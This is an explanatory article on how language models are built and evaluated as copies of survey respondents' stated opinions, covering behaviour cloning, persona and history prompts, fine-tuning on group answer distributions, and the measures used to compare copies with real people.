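# How language models copy people's stated opinions, and whether a copy represents anyone

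## What does it mean for a model to copy someone's stated views?

A survey respondent has answered twenty questions about public policy, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, whether to admit more immigrants, and how far to trust scientists. A researcher gives these answers to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and asks it how this person would answer a twenty-first question. Often the person has already answered that question, and the researcher withholds the answer from the model in order to check the model's answer against it. A question used this way is called a held-out question.

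Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, call this task personalized survey response prediction and explain who wants it. Organisations keep the results of large surveys and would like to put new questions to the same people, but some of those people have dropped out, some are tired of surveys, and the rest expect more money than last time. A model that answered for them would be cheap. Applying the same technique to thousands of respondents produces a synthetic sample, a set of model-generated respondents meant to stand for a population. Polling and market research companies already sell these samples. Other researchers want a model that could take an absent person's place in a group decision.

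### Behaviour cloning

Engineers were copying people in this way long before language models existed, by recording what a person does in many situations and training a machine to do the same. This method is called behaviour cloning, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a program learns from demonstrations without a score for how well it is doing.

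The best-known early case of this kind of copying is a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a van. It took in a camera image of the road ahead and put out a steering direction. In the version described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), the network learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, each paired with the correct direction, and then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau planned to train the network on a human driver, and *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how he did so. A person drove at about four miles per hour for some five minutes while the network adjusted its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) to match the driver's steering. The network could then follow that road,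 including parts it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour.

The driver is the demonstrator. Each camera image is a situation, written $x$, and the direction the driver steered is the response, $u$. What the network learns is a policy, $\pi(u \mid x)$, which gives every possible response a probability in every situation. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded responses as probable as possible, taken over all $n$ records:

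$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(u_i \mid x_i)$$

The logarithm sets the penalty for a miss. A policy that gave the recorded response a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 on that record, and one that gave it 0.1 loses 2.3. (Pomerleau's network used a slightly different rule. It learned to produce a hump of activation centred on the right direction, which he treated as a probability distribution over directions.)

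A language model's response is text, so the model scores it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token's probability depends on the situation and the tokens before it. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives the formula in this form, averaged over the response's tokens, and equates behaviour cloning with supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used the same objective to train models to write the comments that particular people had written in a group discussion.

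Carried over to a survey, the parts line up as follows.

| | Self-steering van | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | the driver | the respondent |
| Situation $x$ | a camera image | the question, its answer options and the respondent's profile |
| Response $u$ | a steering direction | the option the respondent chose |
| Policy $\pi$ | a probability for each direction | a probability for each option |
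| Records | a few minutes of driving | answered questions, from this respondent or from many |
| Test | a road the network has not seen | a held-out question |

The profile is the information about a person or group that the model has before it answers. It may contain the twenty earlier answers, or only traits such as age, sex, education, region and party. A profile with only traits is a demographic persona.

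The comparison is weakest in the row for records. Pomerleau took about 50 camera images from five minutes of driving and turned each into 15 training examples, about 750 in all. A survey respondent may supply only twenty answers, so most of what a survey clone learns has to come from other people's answers.

### Trained copies and prompted copies

In the strict sense of behaviour cloning, a researcher trains the model's weights on people's answers. Li and colleagues first train a model on the answers of all respondents together, then fit a small correction for each person to that person's own 20 to 40 answers, which takes a minute or two on a single processor. In the loose sense, a researcher does no new training, but writes the person's profile into the prompt and asks for the answer. This still relies on imitation, because a language model's training text can itself be treated as demonstrations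 of human behaviour, as Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. But those demonstrations come from people in general, so the prompt has to narrow them down to one person.

Li and colleagues compared a small open model trained with personal corrections to GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025 that was given information about the person in its prompt. On a Pew survey about trust in science, the trained model gave the respondent's actual answer 79% of the time. GPT-5 did so 62% of the time with a profile alone and 70% when the prompt also included the five most relevant earlier answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the trained model scored 46%, while GPT-5 scored 47% with a profile and 51% with the earlier answers added. Information about the particular person helped on all five surveys, and adding the five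 earlier answers raised GPT-5's accuracy by between 4 and 12 percentage points. Both kinds of model count as copies here.

### What cloning gets wrong

A clone learns which cues go with which responses, but not the reasons why. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the two always go together in the recordings, and it drives badly on the road. A network with the dashboard masked has to find something else that predicts braking, such as a pedestrian, and drives well. They also reproduce figures from a simulated driving experiment in which a policy that could see the car's recent path scored better on held-out recordings than one that could not, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove.

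In a survey, party might play the same role as the brake light. Suppose a respondent opposes a fuel tax because she drives forty miles to work, and also votes for a party whose supporters mostly oppose the tax. A clone can predict her answer correctly from her party alone. As long as her answer matches her party's position, held-out questions of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. If the party then comes out in favour of the tax, the clone is likely to change its answer, even though she is unlikely to change hers.

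Models can also struggle in situations their training data didn't cover. Pomerleau found that a network trained on drawn roads with gentle bends became confused at a sharp real one. Recordings of a human driver had a different gap, because the driver kept to the middle of the road and the network never saw how to get back there. Pomerleau filled this gap by shifting each camera image sideways in software to make fourteen more, in which the van seemed to be off-centre, and working out the corrected steering for each. Geometry can be used to work out how to steer a van that has drifted a metre to the left, but there is no comparable way to work out what a survey respondent would have answered about a subject her record doesn't cover.

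Mistakes can compound when a model copies someone over several steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a clone's first mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never met, where it is more likely to make another. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's own situations, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ expected mistakes over $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and twenty steps, that is up to 4 expected mistakes, compared with 0.2 if one mistake didn't make others more likely. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the quadratic growth as an inability to get back on track, and proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions.

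In later work, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that with the logarithmic objective above, the number of recordings a clone needs does not have to grow with the number of steps, provided that the total at stake is bounded and the model can express the demonstrator's policy. However, Sriraman and colleagues find that if the demonstrator sometimes errs at random, the number of fixed recordings a clone needs to match the error-free version of that demonstrator may grow exponentially with the number of steps. They recommend asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations the clone actually gets into.

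How much of this applies to a survey depends on the set-up. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says that behaviour cloning differs from ordinary supervised learning because each action can influence later situations. Predicting a single held-out answer is one step, and if the profile contains only the person's real answers, a wrong answer to question 21 does not affect question 22. Errors can compound when the researcher adds the model's own answers to the profile, or puts the copy into a discussion where others reply to it. This is one reason Jarrett and colleagues distinguish a digital clone, which matches a person's responses in every situation, from a representative. Survey answers are also noisy demonstrations, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

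### Stated and revealed preference

Pomerleau's network copied a driver's steering, which is conduct, whereas a survey records what people say. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they think or want when asked, from revealed preferences, which are what their conduct shows. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences come from choices made under constraints and trade-offs. The two often diverge. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that the values people claim in questionnaires correspond only weakly to the values they act on.

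A copy trained or tested on survey answers is meant to match people's stated preferences. If a respondent favours a higher tax on flights and flies six times a year, a copy that answers "favour" is correct. Using that copy to forecast ticket sales would be a mistake, and testing its accuracy on held-out questions would not reveal the problem.

### Populations, groups and individuals

A model can be used to copy how a whole population divides on a question, how a group within it divides (graduates over sixty, say), or what one person answered. Research began with populations and groups. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), Argyle and colleagues, who coined the term "silicon samples" for synthetic respondents, reproduced the opinion distributions of many American subgroups but did not assess whether the model matched individuals. Researchers later turned to digital twins, which are models set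 up to answer as one real person from detailed data about that person.

A model that succeeds at one target may still fail at the others. Suppose 60 out of 100 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no, and each person's copy answers yes at random 60% of the time. The copies' total will match the people's, apart from chance variation. But a person and their copy both answer yes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both answer no with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree only 52% of the time, barely more often than if the copy had flipped a coin.

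Agreement can be much lower even when the total is correct. Suppose the copies say yes for exactly 60 of the 100 people, and $k$ of those are among the 60 who really said yes. The other $60-k$ are people who said no, which leaves $40-(60-k) = k-20$ people for whom both answers are no. The copies therefore agree with $k+(k-20) = 2k-20$ people. Since $k$ can be anything from 20 to 60, agreement can be anything from 20% to 100% with the same correct total.

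A copy that says yes for everybody agrees with 60% of individuals, more than the random copy does, but it makes the population look unanimous. The same trained model can produce both copies. If the 100 people have identical profiles, the training objective for this question is $60\log p + 40\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of yes, and it is highest at $p = 0.6$. A researcher gets the right total by drawing answers at random from that probability, but matches more individuals by always taking the more likely answer.

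Real surveys show the same conflict between matching individuals and matching the population. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models more and more of each respondent's profile and measured both matches. In 26% of the steps, one match improved while the other got worse. In one such step, on the effects of immigration, Qwen3, a Chinese open model, got more individuals right while its totals became less accurate. It had already chosen "quite good" for 35% of people, when only 31% gave that answer, and with the fuller profile it chose it for 44%.

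There is a similar gap between a group and its members. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 attitude questions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the synthetic answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, and 0.28 with the real participant's answers. The real participants' answers correlated only 0.44 with that average, so the copies were more typical of their groups than the members were.

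This is why *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) sets a stricter test for a copy of an individual. The copy has to predict how far, and in which direction, the person's answer differs from the item mean, which is the average of all respondents' answers to a question. If the item mean on a ten-point scale is 6 and the respondent answered 9, a copy that answers 6.5 is only 2.5 points off, but it has predicted only half a point of her three-point difference from the mean.

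### The model's own opinions

A chatbot will also give opinions when nobody has asked it to speak as a particular person. Jarrett and colleagues separate research on the preferences that models reflect by default from research in which models simulate someone else's preferences. Studies of whether a chatbot leans left or right belong to the first kind. A copy should match the person's answers, including where they differ from the chatbot's default answers.

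A model's default answers still matter because they are what a profile has to shift. Wang and colleagues questioned eleven models without giving them a profile. On party preference, between 27% and 72% of a model's answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Giving GPT-4.1 a fifth of the available profile cut its gap with that distribution by more than half. Giving Qwen3 the same fraction more than doubled the number of individuals it got right, but slightly widened its gap with the population.

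## How is a copy of a person's or group's views built?

The easiest way to get a model to give something other than its default answers is to describe someone in the prompt and ask how that person would answer. A researcher who knows more about the person can add an interview transcript, the person's past answers, or only those relevant to the new question. These methods change only the prompt, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights and requires a large collection of real survey answers.

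### Profiles in the prompt

A demographic persona takes a few lines. For the woman who drives forty miles to work, it might read:

> You are a 46-year-old woman in a small town in the American South. You finished high school, earn about $40,000 a year and vote Republican.
>
> Should your state spend more on rural bus services? Answer with one number, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

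The wording of a persona prompt can affect how closely a model matches a group's views. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tried three formats on 22 American groups: a question about the trait with the answer filled in, a first-person sentence ("I currently reside in the South"), and an instruction to answer as if the model lived in the South. They measured the match by Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability has to move between answer options, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the group's, so lower is better. An even spread over all the options scores 0.178. Llama-3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, scored 0.138 with the filled-in question and 0.209 with the instruction, which is worse than the even spread.

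A prompt with past answers replaces the description with a record:

> A woman gave these answers in an earlier survey. Usual way of getting to work: by car, alone. Distance to work: forty miles. Raising the fuel tax: strongly oppose. Trust in the federal government: not much. State of the local economy: poor. How would she answer the question "Should your state spend more on rural bus services?" Answer with one number, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

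The model now has information about her commute, which it could not have inferred from her party or region. It still has to guess whether a long drive makes her want a bus or resent paying for one.

Examples in a prompt can also come from other people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a prompt for the General Social Survey that includes the demographic profiles of 20 earlier respondents and each one's answer to the question the model is asked. Such examples show how answers vary with traits, but they add no information about the person being copied.

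An interview transcript can replace the list of answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes agents built from two-hour AI-conducted interviews, with about 6,500 words per person put directly into the prompt. The drawback is that this method requires new interviews, whereas many organisations already have survey records.

### Choosing which past answers to include

A long record may contain hundreds of answers, most of them irrelevant to a new question about buses. In retrieval, software compares the new question with every past question and puts only the closest matches in the prompt. It can compare them by shared words or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings.

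Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested both kinds on 500 members of a Dutch household panel. They built each profile from answers given before 2023 and had models predict answers to the panel's regular 2023 questionnaires. With no information about the person, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 47.8% of the time. That rose to 50.7% with 34 background facts, 52.1% when a written summary of past answers was added, and 53.1% when answers retrieved by meaning were added too. Retrieving answers by shared words instead gave 52.9%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by similar steps.

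The total gain is about five points, whereas Li and colleagues gained between 4 and 12 points from five relevant answers alone. One likely reason for the difference is that the Dutch histories came from one-off surveys on other subjects, so even the best match may have had little to do with the question.

Wang and colleagues measured how unevenly useful information is spread through a profile. For each item, they calculated how much knowing it reduced uncertainty about the answer they wanted to predict. The top fifth of items carried about half of the total information. A half-size profile that favoured the informative items held 79–86% of the information, compared with 44–47% for one filled at random. But ranking items this way requires real answers to the target question. Nobody has those when the question is new, so in retrieval the ranking has to be estimated from the wording.

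### Training on individual answers or on group distributions

Fine-tuning a model on individual choices is behaviour cloning in the strict sense, and uses the same log-likelihood objective. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a version that trains on earlier waves of the survey the researcher wants to predict.

The alternative is to train on how whole groups answered. For a group $g$ and a question $q$, let $p_H(a)$ be the share of real members who chose option $a$, and $p_\theta(a)$ the probability the model gives it. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over groups and questions:

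$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p_H(a)\log p_H(a) \;-\; \sum_a p_H(a)\log p_\theta(a)$$

The first sum depends only on what people answered, so training cannot change it. The second is the average log-probability of the members' actual answers, which is also the individual objective. Both kinds of training therefore push the model towards the group's real shares.

Group training can work from published tables, without individual records, and can give a small group the same weight as a large one. Individual training can use profiles that contain far more than a group label, so a model can learn why two 46-year-old Republican women answer differently.

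Suh and colleagues also tested the shortcut of training only on each group's most popular answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.163 this way, against 0.106 with the full distribution. When they copied each answer into the training data in proportion to its frequency, with a hundred copies per question, the model scored 0.107, about what the formula predicts.

*Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning as ways to copy individuals' views, using 500 Pew questions and 76,000 respondents. The table gives the percentage of answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, got right. In the middle column, the model filled in one person's missing answer to a question other people had answered. In the last column, the question was new to the model.

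| Method | Missing answer | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Traits in the prompt | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Traits and 8 similar past answers in the prompt | 45.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuning on traits | 50.6 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuning on traits and 8 past answers | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| Graph network, no language model fine-tuned | 57.0 | 50.1 |

Past answers helped with or without fine-tuning, and the best language-model results came from combining the two. The last row shows a graph network, which links people to the options they chose and learns that those who pick one option tend to pick certain others. It had about a thousandth as many parameters as the language model, and it predicted missing answers without using the text of the questions. For that task, the pattern of who answers alike seems to hold nearly all the usable information. The text matters when the question is new,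 and there the network used a language model's representation of it.

Other researchers have trained models on people's behaviour in experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. They also describe a project by Kolluri and colleagues that used 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. On studies outside their training data, that project's models matched the distribution of people's answers 12–13% better than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

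### SubPOP and its successors

The main test of group training is SubPOP, a dataset that Suh and colleagues released in February 2025. It holds the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, or about 70,000 group-question pairs. The groups are broad and include Southerners, Hispanics, Republicans and people earning under $30,000.

They fine-tuned four open models on it and ran two held-out tests. One used about 500 Pew questions from other waves of the panel, some on topics missing from the training data. The other used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, run by a different institution. Lower distances are better.

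| | Pew | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, persona prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, persona prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Random resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

After fine-tuning, the small model beat a prompted model ten times its size. On the Pew questions, fine-tuning closed 41% to 47% of the gap between these two models' results with persona prompts and those of the resample. The resample's results are about as close to the real answers as sampling error allows.

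The gains carried over to groups outside the training data. SubPOP contains no age groups, yet Llama-2-7B closed 45% of the gap for them on average, against 47% for the groups it had trained on. A model could achieve this by moving its predictions towards the average American's answers, so the researchers also compared its predictions for one education level with the real answers of another. The mismatch grew as the levels got further apart, as it does between real people's answers. The untuned model showed no such pattern.

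More data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72–78% of the improvement from the full dataset, and the researchers estimated that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested whether a model tuned this way is more accurate than the real answers a researcher already has. They drew small samples from five large surveys and treated each full survey as the truth. The samples were off by 0.135 on average (on a different scale from SubPOP's). SubPOP-style training reduced the error to 0.121 and 0.119 with two sizes of Qwen3, but with Llama3-8B the error was 0.139, which was worse than using the sample alone.

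Their own method adds a second stage. It takes pairs of groups that differ in a single trait, such as rural and urban people who are otherwise alike, and pools all such pairs to estimate how the trait shifts answers. It then trains the model so that its predictions for small groups follow that shift. This brought the error down to between 0.103 and 0.113, and they calculate that it cuts the number of real answers needed by 53–69%. The method assumes that a trait shifts answers in much the same way regardless of a person's other traits. That will often be wrong, though for very small groups a rough estimate of the shift may still be more accurate than a handful of real answers. The second stage helped less on unseen questions and populations, with no real answers to start from. With the larger Qwen3, the average error was 0.061, against 0.067 for SubPOP-style training and 0.098 for a plain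 prompt.

The training may not transfer as far as the American results suggest. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 2 billion parameters on the SubPOP data and tested it on demographic groups from five countries in the World Values Survey. Their score combines accuracy for each group, the amount of difference between groups, and whether the right groups differ. It fell in six of eight comparisons and rose in two, both on religious attendance, the subject that overlapped most with the training questions. The study trained only one small model, and SubPOP covers only Americans, so the result limits the claim of transfer but does not overturn the findings within the United States.

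The same researchers found that training on one target answer per question for a whole country can make models worse at reproducing how much groups within that country differ. Across six models, training on Mexican answers moved the average prediction closer to the real Mexican average, but the median score for reproducing the amount of difference between Mexican groups fell from 0.62 to 0.42 out of 1.

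### Reading off an answer

A survey answer must be one of the listed options, but a language model produces text. Researchers can stop the model just before it answers and look at the probabilities it gives each possible next token. If the model gives A 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, with the rest going to other tokens, they rescale these to 60%, 30% and 10%. A single run yields the whole distribution, so SubPOP trains on these probabilities directly.

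*Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes practical difficulties in reading a model's answer from its token probabilities. Several tokens may stand for the same option, such as "donald" and "Tru", so their probabilities must be added. Many providers return only the most probable tokens, so an unpopular option may be missing. The first token may also not match the model's full written answer, which might begin "My answer is". A fixed opening phrase can help with this last problem.

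Another solution is to let the model answer many times and count the results. This needs some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, because a model that always gives its most likely answer would show no variation. Da Silva and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and dropped any group with fewer than 20 valid answers. With only 20 answers, if the model's true probability for an option is one half, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/20}$, or 11 percentage points. But sampling works even when token probabilities are unavailable, as they were for GPT-5.6 Terra, the OpenAI model in their study.

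The model can also answer in its own words, and a person or a second model then maps the answer to the scale. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, calls this open generation. Kinzinger and Hartmann used a second model to convert every answer before scoring it. Any mistake in the conversion then counts as a mistake by the copy. The toolkit can also ask the model to write out a percentage for each option. In the SubPOP tests, Llama-3-70B did worse this way, even with five worked examples in the prompt (0.166), than with token probabilities and a persona alone (0.138).

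The method used to read a model's answers can change the conclusion. Da Silva and colleagues questioned 20 model versions using both token probabilities and sampling. The two methods ranked the versions fairly similarly but sometimes gave different estimates of how much the groups differed. On political ideology, the small Qwen3 model as released showed 42% of the survey's variation between groups when its answers were sampled, and 19% when they were read from token probabilities.

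### Which choices matter

Comparing studies that use different people, questions and models cannot show which construction choice caused a result. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the same people and questions throughout. They took 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and set aside 183 questions from its 2023 wave for testing. For the profiles, they could draw on another 38 demographic items and 728 answers. They ran three open-weight models with five amounts of profile information, presented either as raw questions and answers or as a written summary, and with or without reasoning before each answer. The 60 combinations produced 2.1 million answers.

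Their accuracy score gives partial credit, so a 6 in place of a 5 on a seven-point scale earns 0.83. They also calculated how well the copies' answers to each question correlated with the real answers across people. These are the results for raw answers with reasoning:

| Profile | Gemma 4: accuracy | correlation | Qwen 3: accuracy | correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic items | 74.8% | 0.362 | 71.7% | 0.299 |
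| + 182 answers | 70.5% | 0.337 | 70.7% | 0.359 |
| + 364 answers | 75.5% | 0.454 | 73.5% | 0.468 |
| + 546 answers | 77.2% | 0.542 | 75.3% | 0.565 |
| + 728 answers | 78.8% | 0.502 | 76.7% | 0.590 |

Gemma's 78.8% was the highest accuracy of all 60 combinations, but only four points of it came from the 728 answers. Much of the rest required no knowledge of the person. Qwen 3 scored 65–66% with an empty profile, because many questions have an answer that most people give. Adding information did more to help the models tell people apart than to raise their accuracy. Averaged over all the combinations, going from demographics to the full record added 5 points of accuracy and 0.22 of correlation. The last quarter of the answers added little to the correlation.

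Giving a model a person's raw answers instead of a summary raised accuracy by 7 points for Ministral 3, 6 for Gemma 4 and less than one for Qwen 3. Summaries lose detail; for example, a woman who chose the lowest of six points for how far a statement about getting annoyed applied to her was summarized only as not getting annoyed. The raw answers took up nearly three times as many tokens as the summaries. Reasoning barely changed accuracy. It raised the correlation for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, but made each answer 3 to 21 times slower.

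Kinzinger and Hartmann ordered the answers they gave the model so that the questions on which Germans differ most came first, but using a random order made no detectable difference. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that a few items provide most of the information, because Wang and colleagues ranked items by how much each revealed about the target answer. People may differ greatly in how many rooms their homes have without this revealing anything about their trust in the courts.

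The German figures are weak evidence about opinions, because only about seven of the 183 held-out questions concern attitudes, values or personality. Most cover topics such as migration, housing, work and income.

The other controlled comparison, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), tested ways to organise a survey history. It used the records of 100 people from Twin-2K-500, an American dataset made for building digital twins. A model rewrote each person's record as a profile in three parts: background, how they make decisions, and what they value, including budget and attitude to risk. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, then answered held-out questions from either the profile or the raw record.

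The organised profile was more accurate by 1.27 percentage points on nano and 1.19 on mini. A free-form profile of the same length was about a point less accurate than the organised one on nano, but not clearly different on mini. Removing the headings had no detectable effect, and neither did letting the model that wrote the profile draw bolder inferences. Most of the gain came from the part about values, which raised accuracy by 1.44 points on nano and 1.22 on mini when added to the other two parts. Adding the part about decisions to the other two gave no significant gain.

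Rewriting the record helped slightly in this study but did harm in the German one. The tasks may explain some of the difference. The American test had 80 items on cognitive biases and 40 on whether people would buy products at given prices, and a statement of someone's budget and priorities is directly useful for predicting those purchases. More than half of the organised profile's lead over the raw record came from the 40 pricing items. On the cognitive-bias items it led by 0.84 points on nano and 0.53 on mini, and only the lead on nano was statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, so that pricing counted as one of them, only the organised profile's overall lead over the raw record on mini remained significant.

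## How do researchers measure whether the copy matches?

Ye and colleagues' findings changed when they weighted their tasks differently, and findings can also change with the measure. Suppose ten people answer a question on a five-point scale with 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Copy A answers 3 for everyone. Copy B answers one point too high for everyone except the person who said 5, for whom it also answers 5. Copy C reverses the scale, answering 5 for the person who said 1, 4 for the two who said 2, and so on. Which copy is best depends on the measure.

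### Measures for groups

Polling researchers usually report error in percentage points. Pew Research Center (2023) defines it as the survey's estimate minus the true figure. Donald Trump won 47% of the vote in 2020, so a survey that puts him at 42% has an error of −5 points and an absolute error of 5. For a question with $K$ options, let $h_k$ be the percentage of people who chose option $k$, and $c_k$ the percentage of copied answers that fall there. The average absolute error is

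$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |c_k - h_k|$$

The ten people's answers divide 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% over the five options, and Copy B's divide 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The gaps are 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20 points, which average 16.

A small error for the whole population can hide large errors for groups within it. If a model makes Republicans too conservative and Democrats too liberal, the two mistakes may cancel out. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, from the survey company Verasight, describes an early test in which synthetic samples came within four points of the population's answers, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of the error in the smallest subgroups probably comes from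 having few real people to compare with.

The average error also ignores the order of the options. Moving a tenth of the answers from "agree" to "strongly agree" adds as much error as moving them to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance that Suh and colleagues used avoids this, because it depends on how far the answers have to move. On a five-point scale, the average number of steps is easiest to calculate from cumulative shares. Let $H_k$ be the share of people who answered $k$ or lower, and $C_k$ the same share for the copy. Then

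$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |C_k - H_k|$$

The cumulative shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for the ten people, and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 for Copy B. The gaps add up to 0.9, so Copy B's answers have to move an average of nine tenths of a step to match the real ones. Copy A's distance is 0.8. By this measure Copy A is slightly closer to the real answers, although its average error of 24 points is larger than Copy B's.

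A Wasserstein distance is hard to interpret without the length of the scale. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans answered two questions about vaccines. GPT-5.4-mini's distance was 0.67 on a five-point question about vaccine safety and 0.48 on a three-point question about trust in federal oversight. But the largest possible distance is 4 on the first scale and 2 on the second, so the model was off by 17% of the maximum on safety and 24% on oversight. The distance also doesn't show the direction of the error. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar distance, 0.56, but it overestimated disagreement, while GPT-5.4-mini overestimated agreement.

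Neither group measure depends on who gave which answer, so Copy C has no error on either, even though it is wrong about six people out of ten.

### Measures for individuals

The simplest individual-level measure is exact agreement, the share of people for whom the copy gave the same answer. It treats a near miss like a complete miss, and it is harder to achieve on a scale with more options. Some researchers therefore also count answers within one step, but that can be very easy to achieve. On a four-point question, someone who always guesses 2 is within one step of three of the four options. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a regression that used only demographics predicted Taiwanese voters' answers exactly 47% of the time and to within one step 83% of the time.

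Accuracy, in the sense that Kinzinger and Hartmann use, gives partial credit according to distance:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |c_i - h_i|}{\text{range}}$$

Accuracy is 1 minus the mean absolute deviation (the average size of a copy's misses) divided by the range. The range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest, or 4 on a five-point scale. Copy A misses by 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, an average of 0.8, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.80. Copy B misses nine people by one point and is right about the tenth, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.9/4 = 0.775. Picking answers at random for the same ten people would score 0.64 on average, so both scores are less impressive than they sound.

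Correlation measures whether the copy gives higher answers for the people who really gave higher ones:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2 \sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\bar h$ are the averages of the copied and the real answers. For Copy B the correlation is $10/\sqrt{8.9 \times 12}$, or 0.97. Correlation compares each answer only with the average of its own set, so making every copied answer a point too high doesn't lower it.

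The last measure is the standard deviation of the copy's answers divided by that of the real answers, $s_c/s_h$. A ratio below 1 means the copy's answers vary less from person to person than the real ones do, which is called under-dispersion.

| | Copy A: always 3 | Copy B: one too high | Copy C: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 24 points | 16 points | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
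| Exact agreement | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.60 |
| Correlation | none | 0.97 | −1 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |

Copy A contains no information about any individual, and it wins on accuracy. Copy B puts the ten people in almost exactly the right order. Subtracting one point from all its answers would make it right about nine of them, while no such adjustment could make Copy A tell anyone apart. (With no variation in its answers, Copy A's correlation is undefined, and researchers usually count it as zero.)

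The same thing happens with real data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) ran 19 studies on people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. For one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, giving the model a person's full record instead of only demographics raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

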